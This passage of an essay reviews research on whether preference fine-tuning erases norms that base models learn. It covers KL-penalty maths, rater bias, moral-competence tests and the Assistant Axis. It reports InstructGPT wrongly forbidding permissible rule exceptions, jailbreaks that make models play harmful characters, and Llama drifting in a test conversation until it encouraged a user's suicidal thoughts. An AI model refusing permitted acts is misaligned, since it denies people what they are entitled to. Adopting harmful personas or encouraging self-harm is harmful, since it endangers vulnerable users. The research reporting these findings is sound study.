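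They use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which the tuned model virtually disregards a minority's preferences. It occurs when the starting model already gives one reply almost all of the probability. They assume that the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters, that the network can represent the optimum, and that training reaches it. They sampled pairs of replies from two small models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, and found that the starting model often gave nearly all of a pair's combined probability to one reply. The reward model's preferences were much more even.

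Some of that imbalance may come from differences in length. A reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a long reply is usually far less probable than a short one, whatever its manner. In this test, a model could therefore appear to have an extreme preference for a 20-word condolence note over a 60-word one. Measuring a model's preference for condolences would require adding up the probabilities of all the ways of offering them.

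Xiao and colleagues also disagree with the loss view about what tuning should preserve. They treat the raters' split as correct and the starting model's skew as bias, so they fault the KL penalty for preserving that skew. On the loss view, this is the penalty's main virtue, because the skew is often worth keeping, as when a starting model opens 90 per cent of letters to the bereaved with condolences.

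GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, examine the same optimum and argue that maximising the objective often reduces variety. A training algorithm that produces this loss may therefore be close to the correct solution, even if developers suspect it is faulty. This can happen even when raters are unbiased, if the penalty is weak or if several good answers receive equal rewards but the starting model strongly favours one.

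Their example of a weak penalty is a weight of 0.001, which is β = 1,000 here. With Bradley–Terry rewards on their original scale, a vote of 50.1 to 49.9 per cent would give the winner about 98 per cent of the replies. Few developers could measure a preference that precisely, so chance differences among raters could determine how the model replies.

Equal rewards are common in RLVR. *GIST* (2026), a paper on selecting RLVR data, scores every correct answer 1 and every incorrect one 0. Tuning then raises the odds of every correct answer against every incorrect one by the same factor and leaves the odds among correct answers unchanged. If the starting model reaches the right answer by one method 99 times as often as by another, the tuned model does too, however weak the penalty.

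If raters had no preference among the ways of declining, the rewards would be equal and the tuned model would keep the starting model's habits with each host, so its context-sensitive norms would survive. The concentration that GX-Chen and colleagues count as a failure in this case existed before the reward was optimised. Flattening requires unequal rewards that push towards the same reply in different situations.

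Other papers appear to disagree about whether the KL penalty protects variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the starting model gives every answer some probability, so does the optimal model, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. The formula is consistent with both, because a reply that appears once in 23,000 attempts still has a positive probability, even though a user will almost certainly never see it.

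### Raters' taste for the familiar

*Verbalized Sampling*, by Zhang and colleagues, traces lost variety to the ratings themselves. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process, and the paper proposes that raters therefore favour typical text even when it is no better. It models the reward as

r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α log π_base(y|x) + a noise term,

where r_true is the reply's real usefulness and α measures the bias towards replies that the base model finds probable.

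The estimates of α come from 6,874 pairs of replies in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate replies for correctness and overall helpfulness. The replies in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to judge the more probable reply more helpful. α was 0.57 when probability was measured with one large base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero. But equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be easier to predict, so the estimates probably partly reflect real differences in quality.

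With this reward, the optimum raises each starting probability to the power 1 + αβ. If several replies are equally useful, the tuned model exaggerates the starting model's preferences among them. In the previous section's invented letters, "I'd love to, but" opened 80 per cent of refusals to friends, and "Thank you for inviting me" opened 80 per cent of refusals to directors. With α = 0.57 and β = 1, both figures rise to 90 per cent. Condolences to the grieving family rise from 90 to 97 per cent.

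So this bias reduces variety within each situation while preserving the differences between situations, and if anything it makes the model follow each norm more strictly. But when the prompt does not mention the host, the starting model mixes the three kinds of letter and uses "Thank you for inviting me" 37 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than the others. At β = 50, the tuned model uses it 94 per cent of the time.

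These figures illustrate the formula and do not predict what a real model would do. The researchers estimated α from log-probabilities per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply, and the two can differ greatly for long replies. The formula also measures how typical a reply is for its prompt. If raters instead prefer whatever they have seen most often overall, they may choose the standard thank-you even in a letter to a widow, and the bias would then reduce differences between situations too. The HelpSteer estimate does not separate these two kinds of typicality.

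### When a reward can keep situations apart

A reward model can take the situation into account, because the reward r(x,y) depends on the prompt and can favour formality in one prompt and oppose it in another. Suppose the developer in the earlier example had recorded where each rating came from and included this in the prompt. The formal reply's reward would then be 0.85 higher than the informal one's in the office and 2.20 lower among friends. At β = 10, the tuned model would write formally to nearly every colleague and to almost no friends. Strong training would make the contrast between settings sharper than it was in the ratings, and the minority in each setting would rarely get the style they preferred.

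*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* shows that a suitable reward makes the optimum exactly the desired distribution. The reward for each reply is 1/β times the logarithm of the ratio of its desired probability to its starting probability. The paper applies this to a distribution with two separate peaks and recovers both. In principle, a developer could use the standard objective to give each kind of host the mixture of refusals that people actually send. Ordinary ratings do not produce such a reward, because raters only report which reply they like better.

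Hidden context also damages the norms less than the office example suggests. If the prompt does not identify the setting, the language model has no information about it either. A base model given the same prompt would sometimes write formally to a friend. Tuning makes the choice of register uniform, which narrows the default, but the model has not failed to respond to a setting it could have identified from the prompt.

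Tuning can weaken an existing norm only if the prompt identifies the host and the reward model gives that information too little weight. Suppose the starting model writes formally to 80 per cent of directors and 20 per cent of friends, and the reward model adds its blind advantage of 0.08 for formality in both cases. At β = 10, the tuned model writes formally to 90 per cent of directors and 36 per cent of friends. At β = 50, the figures are 99.5 and 93 per cent, so the model treats the two hosts almost the same.

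Yet tuning has multiplied the odds of formality by the same factor for both hosts, so the odds are still 16 times as high for directors as for friends. The user might add that this friend hates stiff letters. If that would have moved the starting model's odds to 1,000 to 1 against formality, the tuned model writes formally only 5 per cent of the time at β = 50. At the exact optimum, a reward model that ignores the host therefore shifts the default but leaves the starting model's sensitivity to context intact, which is close to what the selection view predicts. At β = 1,000, however, the same advantage multiplies the odds by e^80, and no realistic instruction would overcome it.

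Pooling of raters is the easiest to confirm of the conditions that produce flattening. Reward models normally combine many people's judgements without information about who made them, and Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 37 and 23 per cent from two early RLHF projects with trained raters. Missing context is another such condition, and Siththaranjan and colleagues consider it almost always present.

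Even when prompts name the situation, the training data may contain too few examples for the reward model to learn that situation's norms. Xiao and colleagues trained theirs on a public dataset of 112,000 comparisons. A situation that appears in one prompt in 10,000 would account for about 11 of them, and some of those would reflect raters' disagreements. Reward models usually start from a pretrained language model, so they may generalise well from few examples, but the formula doesn't show how well. Finding out would require testing them on matched prompts that differ only in the host.

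The strength of the training varies widely. Xiao and colleagues used penalty weights equivalent to β values of 1, 2 and 10, much gentler than the 1,000 in GX-Chen and colleagues' example, though differences in reward scale make the values hard to compare. Developers can also stop training before it reaches the optimum. The results vary accordingly. Skobelev and colleagues cite an experiment in which RLHF reduced the variety of summaries but did not meaningfully change the variety of replies to instructions.

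Flattening can also happen in a way that the formula doesn't capture, because the formula finds the best probabilities for each prompt separately. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so a habit it learns from thousands of office emails can spread to letters of condolence, even if the reward model would have scored condolences correctly. The KL penalty offers limited protection against this, because it is calculated only on the training prompts.

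Dierking and colleagues observed this kind of spread when they trained models towards one side of disagreements about cultural values, such as individualism against collectivism. In some RLHF runs, they flipped the preferred answer on 25 or 45 per cent of the training questions to imitate disagreement among raters. Across their set-ups, the models increasingly defaulted to the trained side, even on topics absent from training. The models also became harder to steer towards the other side, more so at larger β. The researchers made the experiments deliberately one-sided and do not present them as a description of deployed models, which learn from many objectives at once. The experiments do show that a preference learned in some situations can carry over to others where no answers were rated.

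## The case that pretraining learns only which words go together

The claim that fine-tuning erases a base model's norms assumes that the model has norms in the first place. Sceptics reply that a base model can write a suitable letter of condolence without understanding death or manners. If they are right, fine-tuning could change how the model sounds, but there would be no norms to erase.

### Form without meaning

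The best-known argument for this view comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), by Bender and Koller (2020). They call any observable piece of language a form, whether sounds, ink or bytes. People use forms for a purpose, such as informing, asking or socialising, which Bender and Koller call the communicative intent. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which the expression e can evoke the intent i. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. Expressions also have a conventional meaning that stays constant across their uses, and this too connects language to something outside it.

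A network can learn from text how expressions are distributed, but Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn what they mean, however much text it is trained on, because text contains only the expressions themselves. They compare this to training a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs, and then asking it to run a program. They call the task unfair because nothing in the training data shows what running a program involves.

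Their main thought experiment has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. While A sends trivial news about her day, its replies pass for B's. When she sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus has no idea what a coconut is, so it sends what B often said in reply to similar messages, "Cool idea, great job!" A may well be satisfied, because she supplies the meaning herself. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot help.

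Bender and Koller tried the request for help against a bear on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots would give sensible advice, so this particular request no longer distinguishes models from people.

The sceptical view's most famous phrase, "stochastic parrot", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. It describes a system that strings words together according to how they have combined in its training data, without reference to what they mean. Readers find the result coherent partly because they are used to text being written by a person. The paper also warned that a huge web corpus over-represents dominant points of view, which would apply to manners as much as to politics.

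### Whether norms need the missing relation

Bender and Koller accept that the octopus could keep up the islanders' small talk, because exchanges whose purpose is mainly social need little contact with the physical world. Declining a party invitation is closer to that small talk than to building a catapult. The loss view also doesn't require the model to understand the exchange. It requires only a link between the text that describes the host and the text that contains the reply, and a predictor can learn that link from forms alone because both texts are forms. Even if the argument about meaning is sound, it doesn't settle whether a base model adjusts its refusals to the host. It does imply that the model would not understand why the bereaved deserve condolences.

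The argument has more force in unfamiliar situations. Bender and Koller deny that enough text would make up for the lack of meaning. They argue that people constantly form new intentions about changing circumstances, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This assumes that the octopus stores replies or matches them by similar wording. A network that had formed a general notion of bereavement could handle a new announcement of a death without having memorised it. The dispute about norms therefore depends on how base models generalise, which the thought experiment cannot settle.

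Bender and Koller concede that a learner could in principle get some of Java's meaning from code on GitHub, because some of that code consists of unit tests, which specify what a program should return for a given input. They add that the learner's developers would have to equip it to recognise and interpret the tests. Records of social life similarly often show conduct together with people's reactions to it, but the reactions aren't labelled as evidence about norms. Whether a network can use them without such labels is again a question for experiments.

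The argument also applies only to systems trained purely to predict text. Bender and Koller exempt models trained on data that specifies how pieces of text relate in meaning, such as reading-comprehension questions with answers. A rater's judgement that one reply suits a prompt better than another seems to be information of this kind. If so, preference fine-tuning might give a model its first real information about norms, the opposite of what the loss view claims. This possibility fits a recollection in Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, where a researcher who tests models on ethics says early systems were so poor that even minimal moral competence seemed out of reach, until "things changed with instruction-tuning". But base models often don't respond to a question with an answer, so tuning may only have made existing knowledge easier to observe. The argument also only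 partly covers modern base models, since developers such as the Olmo 3 team mix instruction data into midtraining.

It is also unclear what evidence would count against Bender and Koller. They discuss systems that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, and write that their conclusion would seem to be contradicted if these systems matched ones trained on human translations. But they then suggest that accurate translation may not require understanding. A sceptic could respond to any success on a test of norms in the same way. The sceptical view can therefore be tested only if its supporters say in advance which failures they expect.

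### Performance and competence

A newer sceptical argument does specify such failures. UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham news site, describes a paper in *Nature* by Haas and colleagues, who include the philosopher Joshua May and researchers at Google DeepMind. They distinguish moral performance (producing morally appropriate outputs) from moral competence (producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations). For example, a model that offers condolences because it has seen the word "funeral" performs well, but it is competent only if it offers them because somebody has died and the reader is grieving.

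May doubts that current systems are competent but thinks future ones might be, whereas Bender and Koller rule out learning meaning from text in principle. Competence in May's sense doesn't require a model to explain itself, since people also follow norms they cannot put into words. A researcher can test for it by changing the morally relevant facts and seeing whether the response changes, then changing irrelevant facts and seeing whether it stays the same. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but usually acceptable when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference.

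Haas and colleagues also want new questions, because models' training data includes the standard moral dilemmas and commentary on them. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother, a situation presumably seldom discussed on the web. They point out that small changes to a question's structure can also produce very different answers. The hardest problem they raise is that norms differ among cultures, so no single answer key would work for all of them. They suggest an international effort to write tests for particular cultures.

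### A test with nearly the same words

The sceptical view predicts that a model's judgements will follow wording and familiar phrases, so they should not change when the situation changes but the wording stays almost the same. The invitation example can supply a pair of cases that differ in this way.

Suppose a woman writes to her father's former workmate: "On Saturday we are giving a lunch to celebrate Dad's forty years at the firm. He would love to see you there." In another version, she ends with "He would have loved to see you there." Only the verb differs, but the change suggests that her father has died. The reply "Sorry, I'm away, but tell him congratulations!" would be friendly in the first case and painful in the second.

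The words "celebrate", "lunch" and "forty years" suggest congratulations in both cases. A model that relied on such associations would congratulate the father both times, while one that tracked the situation would offer condolences to the second family. The test should also include a control that changes the wording but not the situation, for example by moving the lunch to Sunday and reversing the order of the sentences. A competent model would still offer congratulations.

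Passing this test would refute only the crude view that a model counts nearby words. "Would have loved" is a pattern, and a network could learn that it often follows the mention of a death. Bender and Koller could accept that result without conceding that the model understands anything. A researcher would also need to ask some people how they read the pair before using it, since a few might think the father was only ill or abroad.

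### When a rule allows exceptions

In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) tested models on 148 short stories about whether someone may break a rule, many of them small variations of the same situation. Sixty-six concern jumping a queue, 54 damaging a neighbour's property, and 28 a rule invented for the study, which bans children at a summer camp from doing cannonballs into the pool. People in the United States had judged the same stories. Five per cent would let a traveller go to the front because his flight leaves in three hours, while 88 per cent would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar order without waiting.

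The researchers varied who gains, who loses and whether breaking the rule would defeat its purpose. In some camp stories, the rule protects children's paintings from splashes, and in others it protects an art class from noise. A quiet jump that makes a big splash is a problem only in the stories about paintings. A model cannot get such cases right just by knowing that people generally disapprove of breaking rules.

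The models included GPT-3, which had only been pretrained, and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned with human feedback. The table gives averages over four wordings of the prompt. The last column shows the average absolute difference between a model's probability of permitting the act and the proportion of people who permitted it.

| | Correct verdicts | Errors that wrongly forbid | Distance from people's split |
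|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 61% | 100% | 0.26 |
| GPT-3 | 59% | 81% | 0.27 |
| InstructGPT | 64% | 99% | 0.38 |
| InstructGPT with guiding questions | 66% | 67% | 0.38 |

This is weak support for the loss view, because GPT-3 provides little evidence of a flexible norm that tuning could have destroyed. Although the tuned model gave slightly more correct verdicts than GPT-3, nearly all its errors came from applying the rule too strictly, and its probabilities were further from people's. But GPT-3 did no better than a procedure that always answers "no", and its probabilities may have been close to people's mainly because it was unsure. Its cross-entropy, another measure of the mismatch, was 0.72. A model that gave "yes" and "no" equal probability every time would score 0.69 if the measure uses natural logarithms.

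Prompting InstructGPT with the guiding questions, about the rule's purpose and who would gain or lose, before it gave its verdict greatly reduced its tendency to forbid. On the queue stories, its F1 score, which reflects errors on both kinds of case, rose from 42 to 62 out of 100. At least some of the rigidity therefore came from how the model answered a direct question, and it could use relevant facts when the prompt drew attention to them.

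Other results support the sceptics. When Jin and colleagues asked InstructGPT to explain its verdicts, 79 per cent of the explanations quoted the rule without mentioning the new circumstances. The model ruled out jumping into the pool even when there was no art class to disturb, and described a girl who had cut the line to say thank you as "disrespectful". When asked whether an act would defeat the purpose of the rule, it was right 40 per cent of the time, against 37 per cent for random answers.

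They also directly measured how much the model relied on wording. For every pair of stories, they compared the similarity of the texts with the similarity of the model's verdicts. A correlation near 1 would mean that similar wording led to similar verdicts. The correlation was only 0.19 across all the stories, which is hard to reconcile with a model that merely matches words, but it was 0.90 among stories about queues for a bathroom. Stories with similar wording often deserve similar verdicts, so even a careful human judge would show some correlation, and the paper gives no human figure for comparison. The correlation also varies widely across small groups of stories, and was −0.87 among those containing the word "hundred".

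All these models are now old, but the study's design is still useful, and it is one of the few studies to compare a pretrained model with a related fine-tuned one. However, InstructGPT's training combined supervised fine-tuning with preference data, so the differences between the two models cannot be attributed to preference fine-tuning alone.

### Rewording the question

More recent work finds that tuned models are often sensitive to details that should not matter. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* used scenarios from the Moral Machine, in which a self-driving car must endanger one group or another. Even very subtle changes to how the prompt labelled the options, with nothing else changed, altered the researchers' conclusions about which lives a model preferred to save. Some of the inconsistency in one small chat model, Llama 2 7B, had little to do with morality,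 because the model could not consistently follow the instructions. In opinion surveys, the order of the answers can also affect a model's choice.

Haas and colleagues cite a case in which models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they were asked for a short free reply or given multiple choices. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) also cites earlier experiments in which rewording a case without changing its moral content reversed models' ethical verdicts. People who follow a norm are sometimes swayed by wording too, but a verdict that a trivial change can reverse is poor evidence that the model was responding to the situation.

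Some of this fragility may come from post-training, in which case it is weak evidence about what pretraining teaches. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) asked models to make or advise on decisions in moral dilemmas. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the models consistently favoured doing nothing over acting and tended to answer "no" more often than "yes". A model that tends to say "no" may advise against reporting a friend's fraud, but advise reporting it when asked whether to keep quiet. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning and concluded that these biases probably came from fine-tuning models as chatbots.

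Sceptics take sensitivity to wording as a sign that pretraining taught only wording, but this finding suggests that these models acquired that sensitivity after pretraining. The finding also gives the loss view some support, because a learned inclination to say "no" could override a judgement that the base model would have adapted to the case. It doesn't show that the base models judged the dilemmas well, since a model without a bias towards "no" can still give poor advice.

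### Tuned models that judge well

Many people think chatbots give good advice about conduct, but the advice should be bad if preference fine-tuning erased norms altogether. *Scientific American* describes a working paper that compared GPT-4's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* ethics column. Students, experts in ethics and 100 people recruited online saw no significant difference in value between the two.

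Such a result counts against the view that a chatbot has lost every norm. It also counts against the crudest sceptical view, since readers' letters to an ethics column describe complicated circumstances that a reply assembled from loosely associated words would seldom address. But readers may reward advice for being polished and sympathetic, and preference fine-tuning trains models to write what readers reward. Their approval shows that the model performs well, but showing that it is competent in May's sense requires further evidence about what the advice depends on.

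Kilov and colleagues came closer to providing it, with two experiments that examined models' reasoning as well as their verdicts. The first used short ethical stories of the standard kind, in which nearly every detail matters, and the models generally did better than ordinary people. The second used new stories that buried the relevant details among irrelevant ones, and several models did worse than people. The contrast supports Haas and colleagues' worry that familiar tests overstate the models' ability. A real invitation is more like the second kind of story, since the only mention of a death might be in the middle of a long email about parking and food.

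The setback affected several of the models but not all, so it reveals a weakness in those models rather than a limit on what any system trained on text could do. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, describe recent studies, including an ambitious one with human-written marking schemes for 1,000 cases, as broadly pessimistic about frontier models' moral competence. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* links the field's conflicting conclusions to differences in how tests define moral competence.

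### Following the custom or the person

Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, tested what models do when a local custom conflicts with what someone wants. At a dinner in India, for example, guests may be expected to wait for the host, but one of them would like to start while the food is hot. Each item describes the people and the setting, and the model chooses between following the custom and allowing the preference, with the right choice varying across items.

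Some of the customs come from NormAd, a collection of 2,633 stories about etiquette in 75 countries, each labelled as socially acceptable, unacceptable or neutral. Others come from a broader collection based on Wikipedia. A GPT model wrote the conflicting preferences, and people checked a sample. The researchers produced 318,720 items by varying the age, gender and country of the people involved. Every item includes the customary action as an option, so the items measure how much weight a model gives a custom more than whether it would have known the custom unaided.

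The tuned models differed greatly. With no instruction to balance the two considerations, Llama allowed the preference 33 per cent of the time and Mistral almost never did. Borah and colleagues then compared tuned models from five families with their base versions. Tuning moved Llama strongly, and Qwen slightly, towards allowing preferences. It moved DeepSeek, OLMo and Mistral towards following customs, Mistral most of all. Borah and colleagues suggest that developers' aims may explain some of this. For example, Meta describes tuning Llama with human feedback for helpfulness and safety, and a helpful assistant might defer to what an individual wants. They do not present this as proof, because the published descriptions contain little detail about the data or the standards raters applied.

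These results count against the idea that tuning pushes every model towards the same norms, but they are compatible with each company tuning its model towards its own. But a shift in the average cannot show whether a model became more or less responsive to situations. Llama might allow preferences in a third of cases because it ignores the circumstances and chooses at random, or because it distinguishes between a host who minds and one who does not.

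Tuned Llama's choices did depend on circumstances. It allowed the preference more often when the other person shared it. Mistral hardly changed its choice even then, which looks like the flattening that the loss view describes. But always following the custom in these stories still requires different actions in different countries, such as clearing one's plate in Ukraine and leaving a tip of 15 to 20 per cent in the United States. Mistral appears to lack a sense of when a custom is negotiable.

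Averaged over the models, country made a difference of 7.8 per cent, while age and gender each made a difference of about 1 per cent or less. Llama was most willing to set customs aside in Australia, Brazil, New Zealand, Canada and the United States, and least willing in Bangladesh, South Sudan, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Saudi Arabia. A sceptic could reasonably see this as an association between the names of countries and ideas about tradition. Borah and colleagues themselves warn that the pattern may reflect stereotypes or uneven training data. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study that found a related distortion, in which models overestimated how much people in Western countries care about moral concerns and underestimated it for people elsewhere.

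Borah and colleagues compared the models with people, using 4,098 judgements from 200 participants in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They asked participants what they would do and, separately, what would be socially appropriate. The models generally matched the majority better on what was appropriate than on what people said they would do. Tuning could explain this if it favours approval over prediction, but the comparison included no base models, so the models could equally have learned it in pretraining.

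Participants disagreed most about stories set in their own country. The models did not reproduce this uncertainty, and across stories, the variation in a model's answers had a correlation of at most 0.24 with the variation in people's answers. A model can therefore predict the majority's answer but be poor at predicting how many people would dispute it. This supports a moderate scepticism, in which models learn the standard account of a country's manners much better than they learn how its inhabitants disagree about them.

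### The missing comparison

Most tests of norms, including those of Kilov and colleagues, use only finished chatbots, so they can't show which phase of training caused a failure. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers that test models' ethical competence and finds that they give too much weight to whether verdicts are correct. Few of the papers check whether a model can be steered from one ethical framework to another, so the literature also provides little evidence about the more serious kinds of loss.

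Only a few studies compare a base model with a tuned version of it. Jin and colleagues' comparison is from 2022, and its base model, the even older GPT-3, did no better than always giving the same answer would have. Cheung and colleagues found biases that tuning probably introduced, which doesn't show that tuning removed a norm. Borah and colleagues cover the most model families, but their items offer a choice between two ready-made actions, and the published comparison reports how often each model chose the customary action, not how sharply it distinguished between situations.

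None of these comparisons separates the effect of preference fine-tuning from that of SFT. Olmo 3's checkpoints would allow a researcher to do so by giving the two invitations about the father to the base model, the SFT model and the preference-tuned model, and measuring how much more probable condolences become when "would love" changes to "would have loved". If the base model showed no increase, the sceptics would be right about this case. If the increase was large in the first two models and small in the third, preference fine-tuning would have weakened the earlier models' response to the situation.

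## The case that fine-tuning selects a default and leaves the rest in place

A preference-tuned model that congratulates the dead father's family might still write a good condolence letter if the user asked differently. This possibility is the basis of the selection view, which is that post-training only picks a default from the many voices a model learned in pretraining.

The early evidence for this view showed that a base model already contains most of an assistant. The view also requires that an assistant still contain most of its base model, which is harder to establish.

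### How little it takes to make an assistant

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it only which of the formats it has already learned it should use with users. If so, a small number of examples should be enough for that later training. The researchers fine-tuned a version of the base model LLaMA with 65 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on 1,000 prompts with answers, using SFT alone. Three-quarters of the examples came from web forums and a how-to site, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. The prompts varied widely, but all the answers were in the style of a helpful assistant.

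People then compared the model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other chatbots. They rated its answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65 per cent. Those rivals are long out of date, but the result showed that 1,000 examples were enough to turn a base model into a passable assistant. It could also hold a conversation, although none of the examples was a dialogue.

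The experiment also shows that a developer can teach a model a consistent style without preference data. Zhou and colleagues filtered out forum answers written in the first person, and many of the answers they wrote themselves began by acknowledging the question. But the comparison measured only the quality of the model's default answers, so it doesn't show whether the model kept its other styles.

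Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared base and tuned models token by token. They had the chat version of Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable token. At each point they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's choice. That token was the base model's first choice 77.7 per cent of the time and among its top three 92.2 per cent of the time. The two models usually matched on the facts. They differed mostly near the start of an answer, and the differences involved words such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", along with warnings and refusals.

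This test makes the models look more alike than they are, because the base model always continued an answer that the chat model had begun. After "Thank you so much for your kind invitation", any good predictor will continue in the same tone. In a letter declining an invitation, much of the norm is expressed through the words that Lin and colleagues call stylistic. A writer chooses between "I'd love to, but" and "I am so sorry for your loss" in the first few tokens, so tuning could change very few tokens and still ruin the letter.

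Lin and colleagues then tried to make a base model act as an assistant without fine-tuning. Their method, URIAL, puts a 1,011-token prompt before the user's question, made up of general instructions and three sample exchanges. The sample answers restate the question, list some points and end with a friendly summary. In one exchange, a user asks how to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer offers comfort and better ideas. OpenAI models rated the base model's answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, clarity and safety, and the table gives the averages.

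| Base model | Question in a plain template | With URIAL | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Prompting the two stronger base models with a page of text worked slightly better than the developer's own post-training. Lin and colleagues caution that coding, mathematics and agentic tasks may still require training.

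### What became of the hypothesis

Later researchers found the original hypothesis too strong and too vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes critiques by Raghavendra and colleagues and by Lambert, who point out that on many tasks a model keeps improving long after the first few examples. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tested how much of a tuned model's behaviour could be reproduced by adjusting only the base model's last step, which turns its internal state into token probabilities. This made the model safe and removed toxic language, but the adjusted model fell short of the tuned model on school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats popular falsehoods.

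Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate the hypothesis in terms of information. They define the complexity of a task T at score δ as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score. C(T_δ | θ) is the task's complexity when the program can use a model with weights θ. Under the hypothesis, many useful tasks would need a very long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so the researchers looked for short programs that work, since the length of any such program is an upper limit on the complexity. Some of their programs contained a compressed prompt, and others contained compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights.

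A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the base version of Olmo 3 32B to 72.2 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems. Without such a program, the three base models tested scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent. The base version of the smaller Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach the best possible score, while programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to the post-trained version. Post-training had included examples of the same kind of problem, which may explain part of the gap.

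The same measure could turn the dispute about erased norms into a question of degree. If a tuned model needs a longer program than its base model to write equally suitable refusals to grieving families, tuning has made that norm harder to reach, and the extra length indicates by how much. A one-sentence instruction takes only a few hundred bits, whereas a norm that came back only after megabytes of new training examples would be lost for most practical purposes, whatever remained in the weights. The published experiments don't measure this, because they cover tasks such as mathematics, translation and following instructions, which developers want post-training to improve.

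### Other characters in a tuned model

More direct evidence for the selection view comes from the activations of tuned models, the numbers a network computes while processing text. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They drew up 275 roles, such as editor, jester, ghost and hive. Each model answered 240 questions in each role under five instructions, for 1,200 answers per role. The researchers used another model to judge whether the answers were in character and discarded those that were not.

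For each role, they averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a vector, a list of numbers that marks the role's position in the network's internal space. They computed another vector the same way from answers the model gave as itself. They then subtracted the average of the role vectors from this vector and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

A separate analysis supports the researchers' reading of this direction. They looked for the directions along which the role vectors differed most. In all three models, the main one ran from figures such as bards, ghosts and tricksters to consultants, reviewers and analysts, and it pointed much the same way as the Assistant Axis. The ordinary assistant was close to one end of this direction, but nearer the middle of the next nine.

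Lu and colleagues moved models along the axis by adding a multiple of it to the activations at every token. They tried this with roles that a model usually adopts without giving up its identity. When Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. After a push away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Jailbreaks that told the models to play harmful characters normally succeeded between 65 and 89 per cent of the time, but they succeeded much less often after a push towards the Assistant.

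Some of this structure seems to predate post-training. When Lu and colleagues ran the tuned Gemma's answers through its base version, they found nearly the same main directions. They also used the axis from tuned models to steer base versions of Gemma and Llama as they completed the phrase "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant made the base models write more often about supportive work, such as therapy and consulting, and less often about religious callings. The Assistant may therefore be largely a mix of helpful people whom the base model had already learned to imitate.

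The models also moved along the axis without any intervention. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed near the Assistant when helping with code but drifted away when the user described emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training moves a model towards one region of this space but "only loosely tethers" it there.

This is good evidence that tuned models keep many other characters, but weaker evidence that they keep all of them. The researchers built their map from roles that the tuned models could still play, so a role that training had destroyed would have produced no usable answers and been left out. The comparison with base Gemma also used text that the tuned Gemma had written, so it could not reveal characters that only the base model could produce.

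A character is also broader than a norm, so a model could keep the character without adjusting to context. The economist from São Paulo, for example, might write the same breezy note to a friend and to a widow. The drift in emotional conversations does show that a tuned model's internal state responds to a user's distress, but the resulting behaviour can be badly wrong. In one simulated conversation, Llama drifted until it encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts.

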